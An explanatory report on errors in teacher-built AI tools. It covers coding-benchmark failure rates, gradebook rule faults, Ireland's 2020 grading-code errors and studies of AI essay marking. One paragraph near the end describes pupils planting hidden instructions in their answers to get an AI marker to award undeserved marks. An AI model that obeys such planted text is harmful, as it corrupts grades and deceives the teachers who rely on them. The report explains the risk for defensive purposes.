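Error rates also depend on the kind of app. GPT-5.3-Codex, the best model in March, passed 76.9% of tests on apps for one person's use, which often have no login, but only 49.4% on internal tools for organisations, which often have several user roles. It scored 71.3% on apps that needed no outside services and 29.6% on apps that needed both email and payments. If school tools follow the same pattern, a seating planner should work much better than a system that collects trip money and emails parents.

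Tran and colleagues sorted the failures by type across all 16 models. Nearly half (46.7%) were missing features, and a fifth were problems with signing up, logging in or getting the right role. Only 1.9% were wrong data or faulty logic behind the page. That last figure may be too low, because the testing program checks only what appears on the screen, so it can catch a wrong record only if the record shows up there during the test. People are also less likely to notice a wrong record than a missing button. The program would have caught the cascading deletion in *SchoolTrips* only if somebody had written a test that deletes a county and then looks for its pupils' trips.

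Models that opened their own apps in a browser more often tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72). GPT-5.2 did so nearly three times as often as GPT-5.2-Codex and scored 53.5%, compared with 37.9%. A correlation across 16 models doesn't prove that testing caused the better scores, but it is at least a reason to ask an AI system to run the app and try each function before handing it over.

AI systems do better on smaller jobs. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, tested Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 tasks in Rails, a toolkit for building websites. It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%), but scores 78.7% on Vibe Code Bench, where the task is to build a whole app. It solved 20 of the 21 Rails tasks at least once, so two of its five failures were on tasks it got right on another try.

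The same request can therefore give a working tool one day and a faulty one the next. Tran and colleagues also found this when they had three models build each of six apps five times. Most of the variation in scores came from differences between the builds, and much less came from the grading. A prompt that worked for one teacher may therefore produce a faulty tool for a colleague.

### Requests that leave things out

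A benchmark needs requests that make clear what counts as correct. For Vibe Code Bench, product managers checked the tests line by line to make sure that everything tested was in the request or clearly followed from it. This is fair to the AI systems, but it means the benchmark doesn't test what happens when a teacher forgets to mention a rule.

*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, comes closer to that situation. Cognition makes Devin, an AI system that writes software. More than 20 people who maintain open-source projects turned work on their own projects into tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the criteria for accepting a solution, which include conditions that the request does not mention but a careful programmer would infer.

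When Cognition published the FrontierCode results in October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. The score adds up weighted criteria and gives zero to any solution that misses an essential one, so it is not the percentage of solutions that were right. The same model scores 78.5% on Vibe Code Bench. Unclear requests cannot fully explain the gap, because the FrontierCode tasks involve changing large existing programs and the graders also judge the design of the code.

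One criterion is that the AI system should fix every instance of a bug, including those in neighbouring parts of the program that the request doesn't mention, as a thorough programmer would. The birth-date fault in *SchoolTrips* was of this kind, since the rule worked for dates picked from the calendar but failed for typed ones. A teacher who tried only the calendar would have concluded that the rule worked.

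Rules, such as not giving one meeting room to two people at the same time, also failed more often than features in the Lovable apps that Kong and colleagues checked. About 32% of the checks on rules failed, against 24% of the checks on features. The researchers kept revising the apps until they contained enough defects to be useful, so neither figure is a normal failure rate. The gap between them is more informative, and it is concerning for school tools because so much of their work is applying rules.

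### Spreadsheets and data analysis

None of these benchmarks covers spreadsheets, so the one-in-six failure rate can't be applied to an AI-written gradebook in Excel. A few formulas are a much smaller job than an app, so errors should be less likely, and the Rails results also suggest this. But a rule the teacher forgot to mention will still be missing.

*SchoolTrips* contains one instructive failure in data analysis. The app's reports run on queries, which are instructions for selecting and totalling records. Mancas and Mancas edited one query to leave out trips in which no pupils took part, but got the same table as before because the app ignored the kind of condition they had added. They noticed because they were looking for a difference. If a teacher asks an AI system for the class average excluding pupils who missed the test, and the system ignores that condition, she gets a plausible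 average and has no reason to doubt it unless she already has a rough idea of the answer.

### No audit of teachers' own tools

Nobody appears to have audited teacher-built tools for errors as the Dartmouth auditors did with spreadsheets. The available accounts come from people who built a tool or helped to build it, and people are more likely to write up a tool that turned out well. Mancas and Mancas are unusual in publishing their bugs. The best guess at how often teachers' tools fail therefore has to start from benchmark scores. Tools will probably do worse than those scores if the request is vague or the model is weaker, and better if the tool is small and its builder tests it and has the faults corrected.

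An audit would be hard, mostly because of the human work involved. Vals AI puts the cost of having a program click through an app at about $2, but somebody first has to write down what the right results are. For Vibe Code Bench, professional engineers checked each test three times. For a teacher's tool, the teacher may never have written down the rules, and the tool may be in a personal account where no auditor would find it. If each app needed the 20 hours that the final check of *SchoolTrips* took, a sample of 50 would take 1,000 hours, compared with the roughly 160 hours the Dartmouth auditors spent on their 50 spreadsheets.

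## How can a gradebook tool produce wrong grades without any warning?

A gradebook tool gives wrong grades without warning when its code runs properly but follows a rule the school did not intend. A program shows an error message when it cannot carry out an instruction, but it can count missing work as zero, so it does that and displays a plausible grade.

Turning raw marks into a reported grade takes several such rules, and teachers rarely state them all. A teacher might ask for a tool that averages homework and tests, drops the lowest quiz and shows a letter grade. To write that code, the AI system has to decide how to count a blank, and it often doesn't mention the rule it picks. The grade can then be wrong even if every raw mark is right. Using an AI model to judge the work itself is a separate source of error.

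### Blanks and excused work

Suppose a pupil has four marks of 80 and one piece of work she has not submitted. If the tool skips the blank, her average is 320 ÷ 4 = 80. If it counts the blank as zero, her average is 320 ÷ 5 = 64.

A blank in a gradebook can mean that the pupil never did the work, that the school excused her because she was ill, or that the teacher has not marked it yet. A tool that stores all three as an empty box has to treat them alike, so any rule it uses will be wrong for some pupils. For example, a pupil may average 80 on four equally weighted pieces of work and have a blank for the fifth. If the tool counts the blank as zero, she loses 16 points even if she was ill. If it skips the blank, she keeps her 80 even if she never did the work, while a classmate with the same average who scores 40 on the fifth piece drops to 72.

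Sometimes nobody chooses the rule for blank scores because it comes with the programming language. Excel's AVERAGE function skips empty cells. JavaScript, the language of web pages, turns an empty text box into 0 when it converts the contents to a number. A teacher who has an AI system rebuild her Excel gradebook as a web page could see a student's average fall from 80 to 64 because one of five equally weighted scores is blank, even though she changed no rule.

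Typing "EX" for excused work does not always keep it from counting as a zero. Excel's AVERAGE ignores text, but in JavaScript the letters can turn the whole result into "NaN", short for "not a number", which at least lets the teacher see that something is wrong. Programmers often prevent this by having the code replace anything that is not a number with 0, which gives the pupil a zero for the excused work without any visible error.

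### Points, weights and dropped scores

A pupil scores 9 out of 10 on a quiz and 60 out of 100 on a test. Averaging the two percentages gives (90 + 60) ÷ 2 = 75%. Adding up the points gives 69 ÷ 110 = 62.7%, because the test counts ten times as much as the quiz. Teachers use both methods, and "average the marks" could mean either.

A gradebook tool can produce wrong grades when its code ignores category weights or when a category is empty. In a course where homework counts for 40% and tests for 60%, a pupil with ten homework marks of 90 and two test marks of 60 should get 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 72. If the code averages all twelve marks together, she gets 85.

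Suppose homework counts for 20%, coursework for 50% and the final exam for 30%, and the school excuses one pupil from the exam. She averaged 90 for homework and 70 for coursework. Code that multiplies each average by its weight and adds up the results gives her 18 + 35 = 53. It should then divide by 0.7, the share of the weights for which she has marks, which gives 75.7. Every other pupil's grade is right, so nothing about the class looks odd. The same code also gives wrong grades when the weights don't add up to 100%. If the teacher raises the exam to 35% and forgets to lower anything else, a pupil with 80 in every category gets 84.

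"Drop the lowest score" has at least three meanings when assignments are marked out of different totals. Suppose a pupil scores 5/10, 6/20, 40/100 and 90/100, and the tool adds up the points.

| What the tool drops | Score dropped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The fewest points | 5/10 | 61.8% |
| The lowest percentage | 6/20 | 64.3% |
| The score that hurts the pupil most | 40/100 | 77.7% |

The order of the steps also affects grades. Suppose a tool drops each pupil's lowest quiz score. Two pupils both score 90, 80 and 70 on three quizzes. One gets 50 on the fourth quiz, and the other misses it without an excuse. The tool drops the 50, so the pupil who took the quiz averages 80. If the tool removes blanks before it looks for the lowest score, it drops the other pupil's 70, and she averages 85, five points more than the pupil who took the quiz. If the tool turns the blank into a zero first, it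 drops the zero and both pupils average 80.

### Rounding and grade boundaries

A mark of 89.45 rounds to 89. But if a tool first rounds it to one decimal place for display, giving 89.5, and then rounds that number, the result is 90. Where an A starts at 90, the pupil gets an A she did not earn. Rounding twice makes the result one point too high for any mark whose decimal part is at least .45 but less than .5. If marks are spread evenly, that is about 5% of pupils, or seven or eight in a year group of 150, although only those next to a grade boundary get a different letter.

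Software also varies in how it rounds halves. Excel rounds 64.5 up to 65, but Python's built-in rounding function rounds halves to the nearest even number, so it gives 64. If the pass mark is 65, a student with 64.5 would fail under Python's rounding.

The tool may also show a rounded mark but base the letter on the exact one, so a pupil with 89.6 may see "90" with a B beside it. Boundaries written as ranges can cause larger errors. Suppose the code gives an A for 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, a D for 60 to 69, and an F for anything else. That works for whole numbers, but a pupil with 89.4 gets an F because the mark falls between the A and B ranges.

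Another fault can deny an A to a pupil with full marks. Browsers pass form entries to the code as text. If the grade boundary is also stored as text, the code compares the mark and the boundary character by character, as in a dictionary. "100" then comes before "90" because 1 comes before 9, so the code treats full marks as below the boundary for an A.

### Matching names between lists

A gradebook often combines lists, such as a class register and the results from an online quiz. The safest way to match them is by student number. A tool that matches by name will fail to connect "Katie Smith" with "Katherine Smith", leave her quiz mark blank, and then apply its rule for blanks. If two pupils share a name, a simple lookup gives both the first one's mark.

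Some tools match marks to pupils by position instead, as happens when a teacher pastes one column beside another. Say the register has 30 names, but the quiz list has 29 because the eighth pupil was away. The eighth pupil gets the ninth pupil's mark, the ninth gets the tenth's, and so on down to the last pupil, who gets a blank, so 23 entries are wrong. If the tool skips blanks, the class average for the quiz does not change, because it uses the same 29 marks.

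Excel's VLOOKUP function can return the wrong pupil's mark without warning because it looks for an approximate match unless the user asks for an exact one. In an alphabetical list with no entry for Patel, it may return the mark of the pupil just above where Patel should be.

### One pupil or everyone in the same position

An error in a gradebook tool's rules affects every pupil who meets some condition, whereas a typing slip usually affects one. If a teacher enters 86 instead of 68 for one of five equally weighted tests, one pupil's average rises by 3.6 points. If a tool counts excused work as zero and 12 of 150 pupils have an excused piece, all 12 get the wrong grade, and the error will recur next term for whoever is excused then.

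The people affected are different as well. Typing slips can happen to anyone and go in either direction. A rule error tends to push the same kind of pupil the same way, and pupils with excused work are often those who have been ill or have a disability. It is also harder for the pupil to spot. She can compare a test paper with the recorded mark and catch a slip, but when the rule is wrong every recorded mark is right, and she would have to redo the whole calculation. (A teacher's own tests may miss it for similar reasons.)

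Rule errors are at least easier to repair. Once someone finds the error, correcting the rule and rerunning the calculation fixes every grade, provided that the school kept the raw marks and knows what the rule should have been. Ireland had to do this nationwide in 2020.

### Ireland's calculated grades

The Leaving Certificate, the exam Irish students take at the end of secondary school, largely decides who gets which college place. When the pandemic stopped it in 2020, the government issued "calculated grades" instead. As the Department of Education and Skills explained in *A Guide to the Calculated Grades Data Collection*, schools estimated a percentage mark for each student and ranked the students in each class. A statistical model then adjusted the estimates to bring schools into line with one another. Among other things, it used the class's results as a group in the Junior Cycle exams,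 which students take earlier in secondary school, so a student's own Junior Cycle marks did not set her grade.

Polymetrika, a Canadian company, wrote the software. The code ran to about 50,000 lines, and the company kept revising it under a very tight deadline, according to the minister's answers in *State Examinations* (2020), a record from the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. The Department of Education and Skills' *Leaving Certificate 2020* (2020) describes the three errors found in the part that read the Junior Cycle results.

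| Case | Intended rule | What the code did |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects other than Irish, English and maths | Add the student's two best | Added the two weakest |
| Civic, Social and Political Education | Leave it out | Included it |
| Student did not sit Irish, English or maths | Use the national average for that subject | Used the student's next best subject |

The mistake with the two weakest subjects was in a single line of code. An invented example shows how it could raise some grades and lower others. Two classes both average 70 in the three core subjects. Class A averages 80 in its students' best two other subjects and 60 in their weakest two, while Class B averages 72 and 68. Under the intended rule, which counts the best two, Class A scores 74 and Class B scores 70.8. With the error, which counts the weakest two, Class A scores 66 and Class B scores 69.2, so the stronger class gets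 the lower score. A tool meant to drop the lowest quiz can fail similarly if its code sorts the scores in the wrong order and drops the highest.

Students got their grades on 7 September. Casey's *Incredibly stressful year for students exacerbated by results fiasco* reports that a software engineer at Polymetrika found the faulty line on 22 September, while testing results for a different group of students. The department then found the Civic, Social and Political Education error during its own review. The public heard on 30 September, after students had accepted second-round college offers. That day, the Department of Education and Skills said in its *Statement from the Minister for Education Norma Foley TD* (2020) that further checks had found no other errors. Three days later, the American testing organisation ETS, which the department had hired to review the code, reported the error about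 missing core subjects. This error mainly affected students with special educational needs, according to the Irish Examiner's *Further errors discovered with Leaving Cert code during review*. ETS had time to examine only a sample of the code.

The system had passed several layers of checks before the grades came out. However, the checks described in the department's guide mostly compared the pattern of results with earlier years, by subject, gender and social background. They were unlikely to reveal these errors, because similar numbers of grades were too high and too low. The department had also planned to adjust the model until the national pattern looked right, which could have hidden a wrong input. RTÉ's *The week the calculated grades process unravelled* reports that the department's chief inspector, Harold Hislop, acknowledged that nobody had run a full trial of the model.

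After correcting the code, the department reran all the data and had two bodies check the results independently. A second *Statement from the Minister for Education Norma Foley TD* (2020), dated 3 October, reports that 6,870 grades went up, affecting 6,100 students (about one in ten) at 614 of the 741 schools and exam centres. Most of these students (5,408) gained one grade band in one subject. The Irish Times reported that another 7,943 grades had been too high, and the department let those stand.

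The errors affected far more results than the roughly 14,800 grades that changed. BreakingNews.ie put the number of affected results at 400,000, and RTÉ says the errors skewed every student's percentage mark. Each grade covers a band of marks, so most of these shifts did not change a grade. The grades that did change are under 4% of the 400,000.

The remedy was incomplete. New college offers went to 485 applicants, all of whom could start that year, according to a ministerial answer in the Oireachtas records (2020). But the minister said it was "absolutely very possible" that some students had lost a place to a competitor whose grade was too high. RTÉ (2020) reported that Hislop thought the number was small and said the only way to correct this was to reallocate every place, which could not be done. Polymetrika's chief executive, Fernando Cartwright, later defended the work, telling The Irish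 Times (2021) that correct results come through trial and error and that Ireland's process was the only one of its kind to have achieved its goals.

A consultant, not an AI system, wrote this code. Because the intended rules were on paper, the department could identify the wrong grades and calculate the right ones. A teacher who never wrote down how her tool should treat excused work would have no rules to check its grades against.

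Ireland had a smaller failure the next year. The exams body used the wrong version of a grading program for students on a vocational route, the Leaving Certificate Applied. According to RTÉ's *Error found in Leaving Cert Applied grading process* (2021), correcting this raised the marks of all 1,800 students and the final grades of 144. A teacher who has an AI system revise a gradebook many times could easily make the same mistake by opening a link to an old version.

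### Mistakes in marks kept by hand

Teachers make mistakes without software too, so the fair comparison for a gradebook tool is a gradebook kept by hand. Nobody seems to have measured how often final grades are wrong in hand-kept gradebooks. The nearest evidence is about people scoring tests.

Terman (1918), in *Errors in Scoring Binet Tests*, rechecked 843 intelligence tests that five of his research students had scored. About 1.3% of the individual score marks were wrong, but each test needed at least 75 marks, so there was about one error per test. Fewer than half of the errors changed a result, but about 5% of the final IQs were off by five points or more. Roughly a third of the errors came from counting, adding and dividing, and these caused almost all of the large mistakes.

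Marking by schoolteachers may be worse. In 1984, *Test marking errors 'unacceptably high'* in The Press reported on a Massey University survey of 800 pupils in five New Zealand schools, where teachers had marked standard tests of vocabulary, reading and mathematics. It reported that teachers marked about 25% of answers incorrectly. That is hard to believe of tests like these, and the figure may be the share of papers with at least one error. Most of the errors lowered the pupil's score, and they affected girls, weaker pupils and poorer pupils more often, so mistakes by hand are not always random either.

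Other studies report very high error rates, but they count more than arithmetic mistakes. Reed (2015) had examiners rate 108 recordings of children reading aloud, four times each, and found mistakes in the total number of words read in 47% of them. *Administration and Scoring Errors on the Woodcock-Johnson IV Tests of Achievement*, by Lockwood, Klatka and colleagues, reports critical errors on 98.8% of 80 test records, including faults such as starting at the wrong question. *Teacher Trainees' Administration and Scoring Errors on the Kaufman Test*, by Lockwood, Sealander and colleagues, reports that most of 42 trainee teachers made errors but only a few made many. The Dartmouth audits found a similar pattern among people who build spreadsheets.

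Official exam results can also be wrong. In 2019, before calculated grades, 17,000 appeals against Leaving Certificate results led to 6,000 upgrades, the minister told The Journal (2020). The coding errors had pushed a similar number of grades too low, though an upgrade on appeal can reflect a second examiner's different judgment. Professionals who score licensing exams make mistakes too. The Los Angeles Times' *Standardized Tests Don't Always Make the Grade* describes a case in which 4,100 people were told they had failed the Praxis exams for teachers when they had passed.

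Two of the five examiners in Terman's study worked out the IQ with a specially made slide rule, and neither made an error in that step. This suggests that a gradebook tool would prevent nearly all errors in adding and dividing.

His students also made mistakes when they had skipped one of the tests for an age group. The remaining tests should then have counted for more, just as the other categories in a gradebook should when a pupil is excused from an exam. The students had learned this rule, and nearly all these mistakes came from not noticing that a test was missing. Correct code would apply the rule every time, but if the AI system had left it out, every pupil with a missing test would get a score that was too low.

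## How reliable are tools that have an AI model mark student work?

The best AI models agree with examiners on maths and short science answers about as well as two examiners agree with each other. On essays, agreement ranges from very good to poor, depending on the model, the instructions and where students wrote the essays.

A marking tool sends the AI model the question, the mark scheme, the student's answer and an instruction. In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026), the instruction was a single line asking for the mark as a whole number in a fixed format. The tool's code then extracts the mark from the reply and writes it into the gradebook, which applies its usual rules for weights and blanks.

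An AI model can mark one essay two points too low and the next a point too high, whereas a wrong formula treats all pupils in the same position alike. The AI's marks may also change if the teacher runs it again, and there is no faulty line of code to correct. Even if nobody changes the tool, marks can fall because the company that provides the model replaces it with a harsher version.

### How researchers measure agreement

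Researchers usually compare AI marks with those of trained people. Exact agreement is the share of answers that get the same mark from both, and adjacent agreement is the share that get marks no more than one point apart. The most common measure for essays, according to the research synthesis *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It penalises large disagreements more than small ones and allows for agreement that would happen by chance:

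QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ ÷ Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² ÷ (N − 1)²

Oᵢⱼ is the share of answers that got mark i from the person and mark j from the AI model, Eᵢⱼ is the expected share if the two sets of marks were unrelated, and N is the number of possible marks. The (N − 1)² cancels out. QWK is therefore 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between the two marks on each answer to the average squared gap when every human mark is paired with every AI mark.

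Suppose a teacher gives five essays 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the tool gives them 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. Exact agreement is 60%, and adjacent agreement (marks within one point) is 100%. The average squared difference between the teacher's and the tool's mark for each essay is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. If every teacher mark is paired with every tool mark, the average over the 25 pairs is 2.8, so quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 2.8 = 0.86. If the tool gave every essay a 2, three of the five marks would still be within a point of the teacher's, but QWK would be 0.

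Testing specialists generally accept a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) above 0.70 and call one above 0.80 strong. But a tool can score above 0.70 without matching any of the teacher's marks. If the teacher gives four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the tool gives them 0, 1, 2 and 3, QWK is 0.71.

### AI models against trained markers

Fox and colleagues had two examiners independently mark 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. All three researchers work for Medly AI, which set the mock exams and has a commercial interest in the result. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, tested four models on 822 answers from Massachusetts state tests for grades 3 to 10. They gave each model the question, the official rubric and example answers. Some of these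 researchers also work for a company in the field, Colleague AI.

Two studies focused on longer writing. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, used six prompts to have GPT-OSS-120B score 1,500 stories by pupils in grades 6 to 8. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, gave 761 psychology assignments from three British universities to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used 153 assignments to choose the prompts and tested the models on the other 608.

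| Source | Work marked | Answers | QWK, AI and human | Agreement between humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | GCSE maths | 6,013 | 0.86 (best model) | QWK 0.84 |
| Fox and colleagues | GCSE sciences | 25,622 | 0.74 (best model) | QWK 0.69 |
| Fox and colleagues | GCSE English | 899 | 0.75 (best model) | QWK 0.65 |
| Tian and colleagues | State test maths | 332 | 0.81 to 0.95 | correlation 0.95 to 0.97 |
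| Tian and colleagues | State test English, written expression | 228 | 0.39 to 0.78 | not given |
| Xiong and colleagues | Stories, grades 6 to 8 | 1,500 | 0.50 to 0.89 | QWK 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Corsi and colleagues | Undergraduate psychology | 608 | 0.35 to 0.62 (best result at each university) | correlation 0.47 to 0.93 in earlier studies |

There is strong evidence that AI can mark maths well, but accuracy depends on the model. In the Massachusetts tests, GPT-5 gave the same mark as the official scorers on 83.9% of the maths answers it scored and came within a point on 99.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same mark on only 53.9%. In science, all four models matched between 54% and 59% of the marks.

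In the GCSE study, the best models agreed with each examiner more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. This can happen even if the models are not better judges. Each examiner's marks contain some random error, so a comparison of two examiners includes both sets of errors, while a model whose marks are close to their average avoids some of that error. Fox and colleagues also picked the best model for each subject after seeing the results, and their English test had only eight questions.

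Agreement between human markers also varies widely. Two trained raters gave identical scores to about 91% of the stories they marked on a scale from 0 to 4. In GCSE English, where a creative writing question carries 40 marks, examiners reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of only 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. An AI model that disagrees with a teacher about an essay is therefore not necessarily wrong.

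The wording of the prompt made a large difference to how well the model scored the stories. Given a short prompt with the question and rubric, which is close to what a busy teacher might write, the model matched 42% to 50% of the human scores, depending on the grade. The best prompt, which stated what the score was meant to measure and explained why an example at each level had earned its score, raised exact agreement to between 60% and 79%. Telling the model to reason step by step without that extra guidance produced worse results than the short prompt.

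More detailed prompts did not always help. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts per model, and none of the three models did best with the university's full rubric. The best model differed from one university to another, and averaging the three models' marks was not reliably better than using the best single model, because the models tended to make the same error. A prompt that works at one school therefore needs testing again on students' work at another.

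That shared error was to mark towards the middle of the scale, with the weakest assignments scored too high and the strongest too low. In the story study, the model using the worst prompt gave 59% of pupils a 2, while human raters gave that score to only 20%. Tian and colleagues likewise found that their models tended not to award zero, even when instructed to avoid lenient marking. Such a tool can produce a class average that looks right while making the pupils who most need help appear to be doing fairly well.

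All of these comparisons used older models than the best available in December 2026, so agreement may now be higher.

### Harsh models, lenient models and new versions

Two models can rank essays about equally well and still give very different marks. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam marked out of 1,000, and 1,400 English-language essays. On the Brazilian essays, the average marks of the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart, but all 12 models' marks correlated similarly with the human marks (0.47 to 0.56). On the English essays, the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while those of two trained raters differed by about 1%.

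Eleven of the 12 models marked the Brazilian essays more harshly than the human markers did. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a study that found the opposite. Teachers therefore cannot correct AI marks by assuming they are always too low or always too high.

Harshness matters most when there is a pass mark. Sunkavalli set one at 600 and found that 56% of all the essays passed on their human marks but failed when marked by Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harshest models. Correcting the model's average with 100 human-marked essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% then passed when they had failed on their human marks. These percentages are rough because the human marks came from practice websites that do not say who gave them. The gaps between models do not depend on the human marks.

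New versions of a model also changed the marks. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average mark shifted every time, by between 19 and 133 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a teacher whose tool switched between them from autumn to spring would see the class's marks drop sharply even if the writing had not changed. Amazon's newer Nova Lite marked 125 points higher than the old one. Having both versions mark the same 20 essays would usually reveal four of the five shifts. A provider also withdrew one of the models during the study, which would stop a school tool that relied on it from working.

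There is little evidence on whether these tools treat groups of students differently. Tian and colleagues cite research at the testing organisation ETS in which ChatGPT scored Asian American students' writing 1.1 points lower than human graders did, on a scale of 1 to 6. For white, Black and Hispanic students, the gap was 0.9 points. If a teacher added 0.9 points to every score to correct for this, Asian American students' scores would still average 0.2 points below the human graders' scores. Sunkavalli could not check for such differences because the essays came with no information about their writers. Corsi and colleagues found that the models' marks followed features of the language more closely than human marks did. That could disadvantage students who know the subject but write in a second language.

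### Marking the same work twice

Consistent marks are not always right. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) distinguishes reliability (whether repeating the test gives the same result) from validity (whether the result means what it should). Christodoulou and Wheadon work for No More Marking, a British organisation that uses AI to judge pupils' writing.

An AI model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can give the same work different marks. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash marked 435 handwritten geometry exams four times each. It gave 94.7% of students the same pass or fail result every time, but the other 23 students passed in some runs and failed in others. The paper attributes the high consistency to the rubric, which split the exam into 28 yes-or-no criteria.

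Marks varied more in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), where models marked the homework of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1 gave 15 of the students the same total in every run, but GPT-5 did so for only three, and one student's total varied by five points. The paper attributes some of this variation to the fact that users cannot reduce the randomness of some models.

Making a model's output less random does not always make its marks consistent. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 60 physics essays six times at the least random setting. Only about 10% of the marks were the same in every run, although marks for short answers hardly changed. The model ranked the essays in a similar order each time (a correlation of about 0.85), but that order barely matched the human markers' order (about 0.1),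 so it was apparently rewarding something other than what they were looking for.

Having a model mark the same work several times and averaging the results gives a steadier mark, but not necessarily a better one. Sunkavalli found that averaging left each model's bias in place. In the geometry exams, where the model's marks were already close to those of the human markers, averaging four runs helped slightly.

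Code that converts scores into grades can magnify small differences in how an AI model scores the same work. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), an AI system gave students oral exams on programs they had submitted, and a model scored each transcript five times. The five scores for an exam typically differed by a point. In six exams they differed by 6 to 12 points, because a half-point change on one answer had pushed the average into another band of the score table. Similarly, a small change in the score of an essay near a grade boundary can change its letter grade.

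Pasting one essay after another into the same chat also makes marks vary. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), a study of software engineering courses, found that marks given this way differed significantly from those given when the model saw each student's work separately. A tool can avoid this by sending each essay in a fresh request.

### What AI marking offers

Fox and colleagues put the cost of marking 1,000 papers with AI at between $1 and $120, depending on the model, and some of the cheaper models agreed with examiners better than an expensive one did. At those prices, marking one paper from each of 150 pupils would cost between 15 cents and $18. AI marking is also fast, so a pupil could get comments on a draft the same day, while there is still time to improve it.

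Consistency is an advantage of AI marking where the work has clear criteria. A teacher usually marks alone, so nobody knows how much a second teacher would disagree. An AI model can give every paper a second mark, and the teacher can reread the papers where the two marks differ widely. This is safer than putting the model's mark straight into the gradebook, because the model's errors take up some of the teacher's time without changing a pupil's grade.

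Tian and colleagues found that teachers and students welcomed the written comments but were sceptical of the scores. That seems sensible, given how the models performed on writing. A harsh mark on a final essay can do more damage than a slightly harsh comment on a practice essay.

### Missing scores and planted instructions

The code around the model can lose a score or misread it. In the Massachusetts study, GPT-5 produced usable scores for only 158 of the 262 science answers and 273 of the 332 maths answers. Tian and colleagues say such losses typically come from requests that time out or replies in the wrong format, and warn that long or unusual answers are more likely to fail. A tool that records missing scores as zeros could therefore give a pupil no marks because their answer was too long.

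Better code can prevent many of these losses. Sunkavalli asked for very short replies in a fixed format and got a readable score from every one of more than 110,000 requests, but some scores were not on the scale, such as 100 where the marks went up in steps of 40. The code moved these to the nearest permitted mark. A tool that accepts free-text replies is at greater risk. If the model replies "Criterion 2: 7 out of 10" and the code takes the first number it finds, the pupil gets a 2 instead of a 7.

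Pupils can also try to influence the mark by writing instructions to the model in their answers, perhaps in white type that a person would not see. The model receives the answer and the teacher's instructions as text in the same request, so it may follow the pupil's instructions as though the teacher had written them. Telling the model to treat the answer only as work to be marked makes this harder but does not rule it out. Restricting the reply to a number does not help, because the model can still give an undeserved high mark.

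### The Massachusetts essays

In 2025, Massachusetts had to correct the scores of about 1,400 essays from its state tests, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), after a fault in its AI scoring. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the system scores essays using examples that people have already scored. A person also scores 10% of the essays as a check.

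In mid-July, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some scores did not fit the essays. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, re-marked three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had scored 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. The state education department's guide, *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, allows essays in grades 3 to 5 up to four points for developing ideas and three for the conventions of English.

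The district alerted the state during the annual period for schools to query preliminary results. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays, and the state rechecked the spread of scores in random batches. The state said it had resolved the problem by early August, before families normally receive their full reports, and described the cause only as a temporary technical issue. A score of 0 for an essay worth 6 suggests a processing fault more than a harsh judgment, but the state has not published enough detail to settle this.

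The faulty scores affected about 0.2% of the 750,000 essays, across 145 districts. The state said this averaged one or two students per district, but the totals give nearly ten essays per district. If the 10% human check was a random sample, it should have included about 140 of the faulty essays, yet a teacher, not the check, reported the problem. Perhaps the check measured overall agreement, which an error this rare would hardly change.

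Crocker-Roberge still saw value in quick results for schools, but thought that having people check one essay in ten might not be enough for high-stakes scores. The state had a contractor to rescore the essays and a set time for schools to question the results. Teachers who use their own marking tools have neither safeguard unless they keep the original work and let pupils challenge their marks.

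## Why do the people who build these tools miss the errors?

People who build tools with AI miss errors mostly because they stop checking once a tool seems to work. A wrong grade looks much like a right one, and a builder can't tell them apart without working out the correct grade. The teacher in Lowell who caught the faulty essay scores could check them by reading the essays, but to check a gradebook tool, a teacher has to redo by hand the calculations she built it to do for her.

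### Programming as a means to another job

*The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) reviews more than a decade of research on people who program for their own jobs, including spreadsheet builders. It defines end-user programming as writing a program mainly for personal use, as when a teacher makes a spreadsheet to track test scores. Because the definition depends on the program's purpose, it also covers a professional developer who writes a quick script for herself. End-user software engineering is the study of how to make such programs reliable.

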